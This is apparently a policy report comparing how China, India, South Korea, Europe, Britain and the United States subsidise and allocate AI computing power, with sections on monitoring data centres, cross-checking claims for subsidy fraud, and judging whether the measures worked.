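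Cities also try to prevent double claims. Beijing limits combined national, city and district subsidies to 50% of the computing cost. In Shanghai, an applicant must promise that no other city fund has paid for the same expense.

Shanghai asks applicants for unusually detailed evidence. The Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's notice for 2026 requires them to list each job's chip type, number of chips, model size, training tokens, and start and end times to the second. Reviewers can check these entries against the original computer logs. Applicants must also supply an accountant's audit and return the money if inspectors find a violation.

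These entries would let a reviewer check whether a job needed the computing time claimed for it. The sample form lists a model with 9 billion weights trained on 25 billion tokens. At six operations per weight per token, the training takes 1.35 × 10^21 FLOP. The form lists 1,523 days of chip time on NVIDIA A800s for the job, enough for about 30 times as much arithmetic at the chips' rated speed. Officials presumably made up the numbers to show applicants how to fill in the form, but a reviewer who saw them in a real claim would have reason to ask what else the chips were used for.

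### India's subsidised hourly price

India's government subsidises the use of accelerators that private companies own. More than 38,000 were available in early 2026 through the government's IndiaAI Mission, which has a budget of about 104 billion rupees. The government does not pay for the chips themselves, according to *India's GPU capacity may triple to 100,000 by 2026-end* in The Indian Express. The number of available accelerators had passed 45,000 by June, according to *Inside India's Rs 10,372 crore AI push to reduce Silicon Valley reliance* in Financial Express.

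An hour on one chip costs about 65 rupees, or roughly 70 US cents. The IndiaAI Mission invites companies to bid, takes the lowest price for each type of chip and asks the other bidders to match it, as ICAI's *IndiaAI Mission Accelerates AI Infrastructure with 3,850 GPU and TPU Boost* explains. This keeps prices down, but a provider that matches a very low bid has less money for support and spare capacity.

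Start-ups, universities and government bodies apply through a portal. Administrators consider their eligibility, the hours requested and the subsidy needed, and they review large requests further (Singh, *India's AI compute race*, 2026). A person familiar with the scheme told Outlook Business (*Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups*) that the state pays the full computing cost for developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models that others adapt, but 40% for other work. That gives companies a reason to describe fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) as developing a new model. A company could also split a large project into several small requests to avoid the extra review.

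Abhijeet Kate, co-founder of the consultancy digiCloud Solutions, told Singh that the low-priced leases last at most seven days, which puts longer fine-tuning jobs at risk. Completing 10^25 FLOP in a week would take about 41,000 H100s, more than the 38,000 chips of all types then on the portal, so large training runs need a separate, longer allocation. Omprakash Subbarao, who heads a research company at the Indian Institute of Science, says that many of the available chips suit inference better than frontier training and that researchers need firmer guarantees of reliability.

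Public bodies are large users of the IndiaAI Mission's computing scheme, which is often presented as help for start-ups. In March 2026 they had 78 of the 190 approved projects, and start-ups and small firms had 76, according to TelecomTalk's *Over 38,000 GPUs Onboarded on AI Compute Portal Under IndiaAI Mission*. Public bodies' access had mostly been for small trials, but in July Mint reported that the government was preparing to give ministries, research agencies and state-backed colleges large-scale access. If it does, start-ups will face more competition for the best chips.

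By August the mission had approved 237 projects and 9.3 million GPU-hours, according to ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). That is an average of about 39,000 GPU-hours per project.

Providers bidding in the fourth tender warned that rising costs and short contracts made large investments hard to sustain, according to *Nine firms clear technical stage in IndiaAI GPU tender*. In 2026 the government switched to buying five years of capacity. A longer commitment makes it easier for providers to finance new chips, but it moves the risk to the state, which may end up paying for chips that are idle or outdated.

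### South Korea's open call

South Korea's government buys GPUs and lends them out. It spent 1.4 trillion won (about $950 million) on 13,000 NVIDIA GPUs in 2025, according to Lokmat Times' *S. Korea to allocate 10,000 Nvidia GPUs to SMEs, startups, AI projects* (2025). Companies, universities and research institutes had until 28 January 2026 to apply for some of them, with a limit of 256 H200s or 128 B200s per project. The H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100 but more memory. The newer B200 is a little over twice as fast as either.

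The Korea Herald reports that the first batch had 2,296 H200s and 2,040 B200s, enough for about 25 maximum-size projects. Universities and public research institutes pay nothing. Companies pay 5–10% of the market price, and those led by young entrepreneurs get a further 50% off.

This can be worth much more to a company than a typical Chinese voucher. At $2 an hour each, 256 H200s would cost $1.1 million for 90 days, of which the company would pay $55,000 to $110,000. With a subsidy this large, nearly every applicant gains by asking for the maximum, so reviewers have to judge how many chips a project needs. Officials could discourage excessive requests by taking back chips that a project leaves idle.

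### Public machines in Europe, Britain and the United States

Other governments give researchers and small companies free time on public machines. By October 2025, the EU had chosen 19 AI Factories, which combine supercomputers with technical support for companies. Under the 2025 access rules, start-ups and small firms could request up to 5,000 GPU-hours as beginners or up to 50,000 through a fast procedure. Larger requests faced a fuller review. On H100-class chips, 50,000 GPU-hours provides about 7 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a hundredth of the computation used in a large training run.

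Britain's AI Research Resource includes the Dawn computer in Cambridge and Isambard-AI in Bristol, which has 5,448 GPUs. UK Research and Innovation, the public research funder, awards time to researchers and companies through calls with different size limits. A developer using all of Isambard-AI at 40% of its peak speed could complete 10^25 FLOP in about 53 days, but ordinary awards are far smaller.

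The US National Science Foundation began a pilot of the National AI Research Resource in January 2024. The pilot combines time on government supercomputers with contributions from technology companies. Researchers and teachers at American institutions apply with a project proposal, and small businesses with federal research funding can also apply. The resource is designed for research and education, and developers of commercial frontier models get their computing elsewhere.

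### Reserving chips for national models

South Korea has kept another 6,120 B200s for national work, including home-grown foundation models and academic and research programmes. The science ministry chooses the model developers in a competition with repeated eliminations. In August 2025 it picked five teams from 15 applicants: Naver Cloud, SK Telecom, LG AI Research, Upstage and NC AI. It planned to evaluate them about every six months and cut them to two by 2027.

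In the first evaluation, in January 2026, benchmark tests counted for 40 points, expert reviews for 35 and user assessments for 25. The ministry dropped NC AI for its low score. It also dropped Naver, because Naver's model used an image-processing component with weights from the Chinese company Alibaba. Officials judged that this failed the requirement to develop an independent model. The ministry then reopened the competition and added Motif Technologies in February.

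Repeated elimination lets the state stop supporting a weak project and move its chips to a stronger one. But a team that must produce results every six months may tune its model to the tests or avoid research that takes longer. The independence rule is also hard to apply, because most developers build on published methods and software, and evaluators have to decide how much borrowing to allow.

Losing state support does not stop a rich company from training. According to The Korea Herald, Naver Cloud plans to deploy 60,000 GPUs of its own, nearly ten times as many as in the reserved block. The state has more influence over a start-up such as Upstage, which cannot easily replace the public chips.

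India also makes special allocations to model developers. It had received more than 500 proposals and selected 12 developers by February 2026, according to the Press Information Bureau, the government's press office. By August it had selected 20 proposals. The start-up Sarvam AI received one of the largest allocations of chips, 4,096 H100s for six months. BharatGen, a group led by the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay, received one of the largest monetary awards, about 9.9 billion rupees.

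Sarvam's allocation comes to 17.7 million chip-hours, nearly twice the total that ANI reports for 237 approved projects. ANI's total therefore probably leaves out the model developers and understates the scheme's use of chips.

Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam* reports that the Indian government was set to take 1–2% of Sarvam in exchange for subsidised computing. That stake would be worth $15 million to $30 million at the company's expected valuation of $1.5 billion. A shareholding that small would not by itself give the state control of the models.

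Sarvam has since faced criticism for planning a service that runs other developers' models, including Chinese ones whose weights anyone can download. Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan, in *India Wants AI Champions, Where is Its AI Industry?* (2026), accept that a company with public support should answer for the capabilities it was expected to build. But they put more blame on a policy that picks companies without creating the wider industry they need.

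### What an allocation can train

The table converts each allocation into FLOP at 40% of peak, which is about 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second for an H100 or H200 and 9 × 10^14 for a B200. The conversion assumes that allocations of chips last 90 days. For vouchers, it assumes that renting an H100 costs $2 an hour and that a dollar is worth 6.8 yuan.

| Allocation | Chip-hours | Total FLOP | Share of 10^25 FLOP |
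|---|---|---|---|
| $200,000 voucher | 100,000 | 1.4 × 10^23 | 1.4% |
| 256 H200s in South Korea's open call | 553,000 | 8 × 10^23 | 8% |
| 128 B200s in the same call | 276,000 | 9 × 10^23 | 9% |
| Shenzhen's largest standard voucher plus the user's 50% | 1.5 million | 2.1 × 10^24 | 21% |
| Beijing's largest voucher plus the institute's 50% | 4.4 million | 6.4 × 10^24 | 64% |
| E-Town's largest voucher plus the firm's 70% | 4.9 million | 7.1 × 10^24 | 71% |
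| Sarvam's 4,096 H100s | 8.8 million | 1.3 × 10^25 | 130% |
| South Korea's 6,120 reserved B200s | 13.2 million | 4.3 × 10^25 | 430% |

Only the reserved blocks are big enough for a large training run. Vouchers would cover only part of the bill, though a developer could pay the rest itself. Renting the computing power for a run of 10^25 FLOP would cost about 94 million yuan. Beijing's largest voucher would cover about a third of that, E-Town's a fifth and Shenzhen's a tenth. The Foreign Policy Research Institute concludes that vouchers suit small specialised models and inference, while China's leading companies dominate access to the most advanced clusters.

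The totals for the reserved blocks are upper limits, because developers also need a lot of computing for experiments. If one Korean team had all 6,120 chips and used a quarter of the time for its final run, it would barely reach 10^25 FLOP in 90 days. Four teams sharing the block equally would each need about a year to do the same.

The block also would not match the largest known runs. Even if one team used every chip for a single run, it would need nearly three years to perform the 5 × 10^26 FLOP that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4.

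Much smaller allocations can be enough to train useful models. EKA-1, which the Indian start-up Soket AI developed under the national mission, has 26 billion weights and was trained on 7.5 trillion tokens, according to Financial Express. If training used every weight for each token, it took about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, or 810,000 H100-hours. At 65 rupees an hour, that would cost about 53 million rupees, or less than $600,000.

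### Concentrating chips or spreading them

Hari Balaji, a technology consultant at EY India, wants India to give its subsidised GPUs to a few strong developers because the benefits of scale grow disproportionately in frontier models. The size of India's allocations supports part of his argument. If the 9.3 million GPU-hours approved by August 2026 were all on H100s, they would provide 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, enough for one large run. The average project would get only about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, and hundreds of separate projects cannot be combined into one large model.

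Many users, however, do not need a large run. Kate estimates that about 60% of demand comes from start-ups that want to run chatbots and similar services, and another quarter from fine-tuning. He also says that training consumes around 80% of the GPU-hours. Both estimates can be right if a few training projects use most of the computing time. India could then serve most applicants with a modest share of its chips and still give a few developers much larger blocks.

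Subbarao proposes giving researchers in areas such as Indian languages and AI safety a basic allocation of computing time with little paperwork. Start-ups building products of public value would also get an initial amount and could earn more by showing results. He argues that pure first-come, first-served access favours institutions that already have staff to write proposals. Increasing allocations in stages would also limit the computing time wasted on the wrong team, but it would be slow for a developer that needs thousands of chips from the start.

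The case for concentrating computing time on a few teams depends on what a country expects to gain from its own large model. If local companies mainly need a model that works well in their language or industry, they can often adapt one whose weights are already public. A government may still want domestic developers who can train from scratch, for security or because foreign companies could withdraw access. It then has to keep giving a few teams computing time, even if their first models are worse than those available from abroad.

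Developers also need good data, and more chips would do little for one that had already run out of it. Subbarao warns that even 50,000 H100s would not make up for a shortage of text in Indian languages. In the IndiaAI budget reported by Financial Express, compute accounts for 44% and the datasets platform for 2%.

South Korea's division is a reasonable compromise. The reserved B200s make up about two-thirds of the computing capacity in its first distribution, and the rest is allocated through an open call. But splitting the reserved chips among four model teams still leaves each team with fairly few. If the ministry drops two teams as planned, each remaining team could have twice as many chips without the government buying more.

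## Setting conditions and monitoring compliance

Governments can attach conditions to cheap power and computing time. To enforce them, officials need to know what recipients installed, how much they used it and what they used it for.

### Conditions on public support

Some conditions appear in published rules. Others are known only from press reports or exist only as proposals.

| Condition | Example | Status |
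|---|---|---|
| Preference for Chinese chips | Guizhou's grants for buying accelerators | In force |
| Chinese chips only | New data centres with state funding | Reported, with no published text |
| Permitted use | Fujian's aid for developing and training models | In force for 2025 |
| Location | Jiangxi's voucher users must have registered in the province | In force |
| Publication | Users of EU supercomputers acknowledge the support in their papers | In force |
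| Assessment of content | Beijing's vouchers for companies with a newly registered model | In force, indirectly |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | Testing as a condition of receiving computing time | Proposed |
| Reporting | Shanghai's platform suppliers declare their machines | In force |

It is hard to check whether a company uses rented accelerators for the permitted purpose, because an accelerator looks the same from outside whether it is training a model or answering customers' questions. Fujian's industry department offered its 2025 aid to AI companies that bought computing directly from a provider to develop and train models. The provider's invoice proves that a company bought computing, but it doesn't show whether the company used it to develop and train models.

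Location rules mostly concern where the company is rather than where its data is. Jiangxi's voucher rules require users to follow data-security law, which they would have to do even without a voucher.

China's safety condition relies on a separate system, under which companies must register generative AI services with the internet regulator before offering them to the public. Registration includes a security assessment that deals largely with banned content. A Beijing voucher that depends on registration therefore rewards a company for passing this assessment. By then the model already exists, so the condition doesn't affect whether or how the company trains it. None of the Chinese voucher schemes is known to require tests for dangerous capabilities, such as helping to make biological weapons.

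### Foreign chips in state-funded data centres

Under the strictest chip condition, which Reuters reported in November 2025 citing unnamed sources, Chinese authorities told new data centres with any state funding to use only Chinese AI chips. Centres less than 30% complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel orders for them, and officials would decide on projects further along case by case. Beijing did not publish the guidance, and it was unclear whether it applied nationwide.

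If "any state funding" includes small grants, the condition covers many projects. Quanzhou's municipal government (2025) offers builders of AI computing centres above 100 PFLOPS a grant of 5% of their investment, up to 2.5 million yuan. At the cost per PFLOPS of Xingtu's project in Qinghai, a 100 PFLOPS centre would cost about 15 million yuan, so the grant would be about 750,000 yuan. A company that wanted NVIDIA chips could turn down the grant. The guidance probably has the most effect on publicly financed computing centres and the least on large private companies that build with their own money.

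The supply of foreign chips has changed since then. In December 2025 President Trump said that the United States would let NVIDIA sell the H200 to approved customers in China. In January 2026 Reuters reported that Chinese customs authorities had told agents the chip could not enter the country and, two weeks later, that Beijing had approved a first batch for several large technology companies. The approvals suggest that Beijing prefers rationing foreign chips to banning them outright. Because they went to private buyers, they are not evidence that officials relaxed the rule for state-funded centres.

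Chinese officials were already collecting data that could help enforce a chip rule. In April 2025 three national agencies surveyed the country's computing facilities, whether finished, under construction or planned. According to Shanghai's notice, the survey included the number of chips and the share that were Chinese-made, as well as investment, computing capacity, racks in use, design PUE and green electricity. Companies had five days to respond, could not normally correct their figures afterwards, and were forbidden to pass the data to anyone else.

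### The January 2026 monitoring notice

Survey results soon go out of date. In January 2026 the industry ministry, MIIT, ordered automated monitoring in a notice titled *关于全面开展算力态势感知自动化监测工作的通知* (Li Wanchenxi 2026, Securities Daily). The ministry wants to collect data on computing resources automatically from all 31 provincial-level regions and from "key computing firms" by the end of 2026.

CCTV reports that regions and companies will join in two batches through the China Computing Platform, the ministry's existing national system. The notice also calls for checks on data quality and better analysis. Its stated purpose is to match the supply of computing to demand. CCTV's account does not mention oversight of AI models.

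The regional part of the target is the easier one. The first ten regions had connected their platforms by August 2025 (Zhu, 2025, *First 10 Provinces Connect to China's National Computing Power Platform*). In September 2026 Xinhua still described connecting the 31 regions' platforms as under way, although the system had by then accumulated billions of monitoring records. Whether the system can monitor the biggest AI clusters depends on which key firms are included and which data fields are collected, and press accounts of the notice specify neither.

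The monitoring system adds to an existing register. In January 2025 the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization told companies to register every computing centre above 100 standard racks on the national platform. A standard rack is a unit of 2.5 kW, so the threshold is 250 kW, enough to power about 200 H100s and their servers. The register would therefore include any site that could complete a 10^25 FLOP training run within a few years.

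Shanghai places a separate duty on companies that want to sell computing through its platforms. In a June 2026 call for partners, the city's data and communications authorities require suppliers to connect their machines, report the machines' type and scale, and provide a stable service. Users who apply must have a definite need for computing and a plan for research or applications. Suppliers that do not want customers from the platforms have no reason to apply, so the duty does not cover clusters that companies keep for themselves.

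### What an automated report contains

Xiamen, a port city in Fujian, has published the technical specification for its own platform, *厦门市算力调度服务平台统一接口文档* (2025). It is a city's design and the national system may collect different data, but it is a concrete example of automated reporting. Operators of computing centres send the city:

- an ID for each accelerator, with its server, brand, model and rated speed;
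- each customer's name, company registration number and industry;
- the amount of computing each customer rents that day, split into Chinese and NVIDIA chips;
- each customer's use of GPUs, GPU memory, processors, storage and network bandwidth for every hour;
- each contract's price, dates and field of application, with the contract documents attached.

No field records the job, the model, the total FLOP or which accelerators a particular customer used. The contract form lists 13 application areas, from smart transport to smart agriculture, and none is model development. An operator could mention training in the free-text description but doesn't have to.

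The rated speeds are also ambiguous. The specification does not fix an arithmetic format for the speed, which operators enter in "T", and it requires the highest value when a chip has a range. Its sample entries list 280 for two Huawei cards, the Atlas 300T Pro and the Atlas 300I Duo. Huawei rates the first at 280 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, but the second reaches that speed only in 8-bit. A city that added up such entries would overstate its capacity for training.

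Utilisation has several meanings too. Suppose a centre has filled all its racks with accelerators and rented out half of them, to customers who keep their chips busy 40% of the time. Its utilisation would be 100% under the official glossary's definition, which counts racks, and 50% under Xiamen's headline "usage rate", which measures the share of capacity rented out. The hourly data would imply 20% for the centre as a whole. Only the last figure gives much indication of how heavily the chips are used, and it is usually not a share of their peak speed.

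Operators encrypt each report and sign it with a secret key. The signature shows which operator sent the report and that nobody altered it on the way, but an operator can still sign a report that contains false figures.

### Energy inspections

Energy inspectors gather better physical evidence because they visit sites and examine meters. MIIT's 2024 inspection manual, *数据中心能效专项监察工作手册*, applies to large data centres and other heavy energy users, with a suggested minimum consumption of 10 million kilowatt-hours a year. A training run of 10^25 FLOP on H100s happens to use about that much electricity.

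Each data centre first reports its address and floor plan, the number and design power of its racks, its total number of servers, and the proportions that use CPUs and GPUs. It also reports its monthly electricity use, with the computing equipment shown separately. Inspectors then compare these figures with meter readings, original records and bills, and check that the meters work and are properly calibrated.

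Operators also state on the form what kind of work the data centre does, and the suggested answers include "AI training" and "AI inference". The energy records contain nothing more specific about AI development. Operators choose the description themselves, though, and may answer "mixed". Inspectors visit to calculate PUE, so they check the electricity figures and do not need to look at what the servers are running.

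Inspection coverage is expanding. According to China Electronics News (2026), MIIT wants local inspections in 2026 and 2027 to cover, in principle, all companies in listed industries, which include computing facilities. In August 2026 the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization listed 17 computing facilities for energy inspection, including buildings run by Tencent and Alibaba. A longer list names 94 facilities with more than 800 standard racks, including two buildings of the AI company SenseTime's computing centre. The 94 facilities had until 11 September to report whether they had met the energy limits in 2025. The commission picks sites to visit after reviewing the reports, so inspectors will not visit all of them.

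Shanghai's threshold of 800 standard racks amounts to 2 MW, enough to power about 1,600 H100s with their servers. Those chips would need six months for a training run of 10^25 FLOP. The threshold therefore covers nearly every site in the city where a large training run would be practical.

### Whether the records reveal who is training what

The table compares the main records. A dash means that the published description includes no such information.

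| Record | Capacity | Location | Utilisation | Energy | Customer | Job | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 national survey | Chips, total speed | City | Racks in use | Design PUE, green share | – | – | – |
| Shanghai platform | Type and scale | – | – | – | Users' plans | – | – |
| Xiamen platform | Each accelerator | Server | Share rented, hourly use | – | Name and contract | – | – |
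| Energy inspection | Racks and servers | Address, floor plan | Racks in use | Monthly | – | Site's general purpose | – |
| Shanghai voucher claim | Chips used | Provider | – | – | Name | Chips, start and end times | Size and training tokens |

The Chinese state cannot determine who is training which models by monitoring capacity and utilisation. A province could report 100 EFLOPS at 70% utilisation whether its machines were training one frontier model or serving a million chatbot users.

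Records like Xiamen's can narrow the search. A run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 116,000 PFLOPS-days of computing capacity if the chips run at their full rated speed, or 290,000 if they run at 40% of it. A customer that rented less than about 1,300 PFLOPS for 90 days could not have completed such a run in 16-bit arithmetic, and would normally have needed about 3,200. Officials could sort customers by the amount they rented, then look for those whose GPUs stayed busy day and night for weeks. Chatbot traffic usually falls at night, but a company that filled the quiet hours with other work would look much like one that was training.

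This produces a list of suspects. The customer may be a cloud company that resells the time, in which case the developer's name is in the cloud company's records, not the city's. A developer could also spread its rentals over several subsidiaries or cities, and officials would have to combine reports and trace ownership to notice.

The voucher claim in Shanghai is the only record in the table that connects a named company to a job and a model, but vouchers pay for small runs. A developer that trains a frontier model on its own cluster has no rental contract, needs no voucher and might not sell through a platform. The government may have only an entry in a register, a chip count and an electricity bill for that developer. The records are therefore more detailed for small users than for the companies most likely to carry out large training runs.

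That could change if the ministry's "key computing firms" include the leading AI developers and the notice requires hourly data on their own machines. Job logs would be even more useful. Operators of large clusters already keep them, because the software that assigns work to the chips has to track which ones are free. A government with legal power over the operator could ask for a particular site's logs, and could use the monitoring system to help decide which sites to ask about.

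### How subsidies encourage false reports

Reported figures become less reliable when money depends on them. Quanzhou's grant begins at 100 PFLOPS, so a builder just short of that has a reason to exaggerate. The grant clause does not specify an arithmetic format, so a centre with 50 PFLOPS at 16-bit precision could claim 100 by quoting its chips' 8-bit speed. Neighbouring Xiamen avoids this problem because its Data Administration specifies 100 PFLOPS at 16-bit precision in its guide for applicants. Qualifying centres get help with loans, so applicants must also submit their construction and investment plans.

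Subsidies for computing users can encourage false invoicing. Quanzhou pays 30% of a company's invoiced annual computing fees, up to 300,000 yuan. A colluding supplier could bill a company 1 million yuan, privately return the payment and split the 300,000 yuan subsidy with the company. The Xiamen municipal government's 2024 measures offered a larger subsidy of up to half of a company's computing spending, capped at 1 million yuan a year, until the end of 2025. Xiamen later asked operators to report each customer's contracts and hourly use, which would make fake rentals harder to hide.

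Local officials do not always want to find errors in reported rack use, because too many empty racks can rule out another large data centre in their city. MIIT's manual counts a rack as in use if it is filled with equipment that is switched on and working, so an operator could fill empty racks with old servers to raise the count.

The national agencies rely partly on legal responsibility. The 2025 survey made the reporting company primarily liable for its data, and Shanghai's energy notice forbids companies to hide, forge or alter figures. Such rules deter fraud only if officials can detect it.

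### Cross-checks

An inspector can compare the chips an operator claims with the electricity it uses. Suppose an operator reports that 10,000 H100-class accelerators worked at full load for a month. At capacity, the chips and their servers would use about 9.3 GWh, excluding cooling. Consumption is typically 60–80% of capacity, so 5.6 to 7.4 GWh would be unsurprising. If the meters on the computing equipment show 3 GWh, the claim is false, because either chips are missing or most were idle. A reading well above 9.3 GWh suggests undeclared machines.

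The method catches large false reports better than small ones, and an operator that exaggerated its inventory by a fifth would stay within the normal range. Inspectors also need to know the power rating of each chip model and which meter serves which hall. In Xiamen, the city's platform holds the list of accelerators and energy inspectors hold the monthly electricity figures, so the two offices would have to share data.

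Serial numbers can reveal chips that two centres both claim to own. Xiamen gives every accelerator an ID, but its specification does not require this to be the manufacturer's serial number. If operators make up their own IDs, the same chip could appear in two cities under different numbers.

An auditor can check a supplier's bills against the computing time its machines could have supplied. In a 30-day month, 1,000 accelerators provide at most 720,000 accelerator-hours. If the supplier's invoices add up to 900,000, at least 180,000 of those hours are false or were sold twice. With job logs, the auditor can also check each customer's bill by multiplying the number of accelerators in each job by the job's duration and adding up the results. Two jobs that claim exclusive use of the same accelerator at the same time are another warning sign.

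Jiangxi's voucher scheme already includes some of this, since it pays according to actual use and handles claims through the provincial scheduling platform. The platform is a useful second source if it measures usage itself. If it only stores numbers that the supplier sends, it won't expose a false bill that matches a false usage record.

Comparing bills, logs and electricity use reveals computing that never happened, but it doesn't show whether the computing that did happen served a purpose. A supplier and user who wanted a subsidy could run meaningless calculations for a month, which would produce genuine logs and electricity bills. Electricity is a small part of the rent, so the fraud could still be profitable. To detect it, a reviewer has to ask for the result, such as a working model whose size and training data are consistent with the hours claimed.

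### Records in India, South Korea and Europe

Other governments' schemes focus more on the project and less on the site. India's portal records what applicants request, but private companies run the accelerators and hold the job logs, so the government depends on those companies to show that a start-up used its hours as promised. India has the same problem as the Chinese cities with inflated bills, but its tenders fix the hourly price, so only the number of hours can be exaggerated.

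In South Korea's competition for national models, evaluators also test the finished models, which gives officials evidence they can't get from computing records. For example, a complete log of Naver's chip-hours would not have shown that one component of its model used Alibaba's weights.

European users of public supercomputers describe their projects in advance and normally submit a report afterwards. The operators, usually public bodies or universities, have to deduct the time each job takes from the user's allocation, so their scheduling software records its account, number of machines, and start and end times. An administrator can therefore match a named project to its jobs without installing anything new. This gives a better idea of who is training what than China's monitoring of racks and capacity does, but it applies only to public machines, where most allocations are small.

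## Judging whether the measures changed AI development

A city's computing vouchers may change nothing even if every claim is honest, because the recipients might have rented the same chips anyway. To judge a scheme, an evaluator has to identify the change it was meant to produce, estimate what would have happened without it, and measure how the chips were used and what resulted, as well as how many were installed.

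The hardest part is estimating what would have happened without the policy. Suppose data centres in a hub grow by 80% over three years while those in similar places outside it grow by 50%. Economists using a method called difference-in-differences would attribute the extra 30 percentage points to the policy. This works only if both groups would have grown at the same rate without it, so researchers check whether they grew at similar rates beforehand. That assumption is hard to defend for computing hubs because planners picked places that already had cheap power or many customers.

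### Idle data centres in 2025

In July 2025, four sources told Reuters that Chinese computing centres were using about 20–30% of their capacity (Malay Mail, 2025). Reuters counted 24.7 billion yuan of state investment in such centres in 2024 procurement documents, ten times the 2023 figure. A project manager at a server company said that local governments and investors built the centres expecting state bodies to become customers, without considering real demand. Over 100 projects had been cancelled in 18 months, compared with 11 in 2023.

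MIT Technology Review reported in March that many new data centres stood empty, according to AIwire's *China’s Race to Build AI Datacenters Has Hit a Wall* (2025). TechRadar's *China has spent billions of dollars building far too many data centers* attributes the report's most widely repeated figure, that up to 80% of new capacity was unused, to local Chinese sources.

The worst documented case is a data centre more than 20 kilometres outside a western city. *“Eastern Data, Western Compute” is Fake*, an article by Irene and Nick in the newsletter ChinaTalk, cites a state newspaper's finding that less than half of the centre's racks were filled and that the installed servers were less than 30% used. The centre therefore did under 15% of the work it could have done at full capacity. It cost more than 30 million yuan a year to run.

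These accounts all suggest low utilisation, but none of the national figures comes with a definition of utilisation, and the accounts may share sources. The Star's *Tech war* (2024) gives an even lower figure, under 5%, but this refers to the ordinary processors in privately held servers, so it is poor evidence about AI accelerators.

Beijing responded by reviewing the whole sector. The NDRC tightened scrutiny of projects planned after 20 March 2025 and barred local governments from taking part in small ones. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that the NDRC wanted projects to have a contract with a buyer and to meet a minimum utilisation rate. The industry ministry and the three state telecoms carriers were also working on a national cloud service to sell the surplus. Chen Yili of CAICT described a system in which everything would be handed over to the state's cloud for scheduling.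 The platforms running in 2026 are much looser, since owners choose whether to join and what to offer.

### Shortages in 2026

A year later, large companies were complaining of a chip shortage instead. Tencent spent about 79 billion yuan on capital investment in 2025, less than planned, because it could not get enough advanced chips (president Martin Lau, in Business Day's *Tencent to ramp up AI investment after chip curbs slowed spending* (2026)). In June 2026 Tang Daosheng, Tencent's cloud chief, told China Securities Journal that he did not believe any chipmaker had enough production capacity to meet demand.

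Prices are better evidence of scarcity than complaints are. Yicai's *二季度资本开支翻倍增长* (2026) reports Lau's claim that Tencent could make a profit of more than 30% by reselling computing it had ordered a few months earlier. He was defending heavy spending to investors, but Tencent also said it had raised its cloud prices and reduced discounts, partly because memory cost more. In 2025, by contrast, the GPU rental market had collapsed, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's AI data center boom goes bust*.

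Differences in date therefore explain some of the contradiction. China's daily token use passed 140 trillion in March 2026, more than a thousand times the level of early 2024. Yet in June Xia Lixue, chief executive of the start-up Infinigence, told China Securities Journal that AI computing centres still averaged less than 60% utilisation nationally. His company sells software for pooling different makes of chip, so he stands to gain if the problem looks large.

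### Why idle and scarce machines coexist

Many centres have the wrong chips, and some became outdated before they were fully running. Irene and Nick cite a March 2026 report in a newspaper under the industry ministry, which said that several western hubs still consisted mainly of general-purpose computing. Small sites also can't support training runs that need thousands of linked accelerators.

Other machines are too far from users or their data. The project manager who spoke to Reuters said that many remote western centres still missed the 20-millisecond limit in mid-2025. The official figures for 2026 measure delays between hubs, but a customer's delay also depends on the connection at each end. Tang said that a company's data may be in the south when the available chips are in the north.

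Incompatible software limits who can use the remaining computing capacity. Xia counts more than ten kinds of chip in Chinese centres, with incompatible programming tools and communication protocols. A start-up whose code runs on NVIDIA chips may find it cheaper to wait for those chips than to rewrite its code for a half-empty centre that uses another make of chip.

Contracts can also leave machines idle. Fang Lei of DataCanvas says that some of his smaller customers, whose traffic comes in bursts, would have had to commit tens of millions of yuan under a traditional rental contract, while paying only for what they used cost them about 2 million yuan a year. Fang sells pay-per-use contracts, but public centres face the same difficulty. Cao Zhennan, deputy director of a national research centre for high-performance computers, told a reporter that differences between centres' owners and business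 models might be harder to overcome than differences between their chips.

Officials can't tell from a national average utilisation rate whether China has too much computing or too little. They would need rates by chip type, cluster size and region.

### Whether networks filled the idle machines

Supporters say the shared networks have already solved much of the problem. *算得快更要用得好*, an August 2025 article in China Securities Journal, reports that centres connected to the national supercomputing internet raised their utilisation by 40% on average. The article relies heavily on Cao, whose organisation speaks for the network, and does not explain the calculation. For a centre that started at 25%, the increase could mean a rise to 35% or, if the figure is in percentage points, to 65%. The platform's reported output for 2024 was 10 billion core-hours, equal to about 1.1 million processor cores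 working all year. That unit suggests that much of the work was conventional supercomputing.

Cao Zhiguang, a vice-president of Sugon's Henan subsidiary, made the larger claim, telling Xinhua that coordination between centres had raised utilisation across the whole network from under 50% to full load (*织就算力经纬 赋能未来发展*, 2026). Sugon built the network's largest machine and profits from its reputation. Full load everywhere is also hard to believe, because centres take machines down for maintenance and have gaps between jobs.

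Even accurate figures would not show that the network caused the rise, because demand for AI computing soared over the same period and would have filled some idle machines anyway. Seven more centres joined the supercomputing internet in August 2025, so researchers could test the effect fairly by comparing the change in utilisation at those centres with the change at similar centres that stayed outside. Nobody has published such a comparison, so the claims are best treated as promotional, though the idea behind them is plausible.

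India also has idle capacity, though its prices to users are much lower. A senior official told Business Standard in October 2026 that uptake of GPUs in the country was too low, so the government would let the companies in its subsidy scheme sell computing abroad at commercial rates, as they had asked.

The approvals support him. By August, the IndiaAI Mission's ordinary projects and Sarvam's special allocation totalled about 27 million GPU-hours, or about 7% of the 394 million that 45,000 accelerators can supply in a year. The true share is higher because other model developers also received blocks of chips and the owners can sell time privately. Low uptake is consistent with Indian researchers' complaints about unsuitable chips and unreliable access. Singh reports that India's public AI supercomputer, AIRAWAT, has suffered outages.

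### Whether "East Data, West Computing" moved construction

No published study has isolated the project's effect on where companies build. The closest, *“东数西算”工程如何赋能数据要素* (2026), by the Jilin University economists Dong, Dong and Ma, instead measures how far each company develops and uses data. It compares listed companies in hub regions with those elsewhere from 2014 to 2023, using 24,146 annual observations and treating 2021 as the start of the project. The economists built their index of data development and use by having language models match each company's annual report against government policy documents.

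The index rose by 0.0101 more in the hubs than elsewhere, a difference equal to 12.9% of its average. The standard error implies a range of roughly 3% to 23%. Companies in the two groups had followed similar trends before 2021, and the result held when the authors matched similar companies and when they replaced the index with patents in digital technology.

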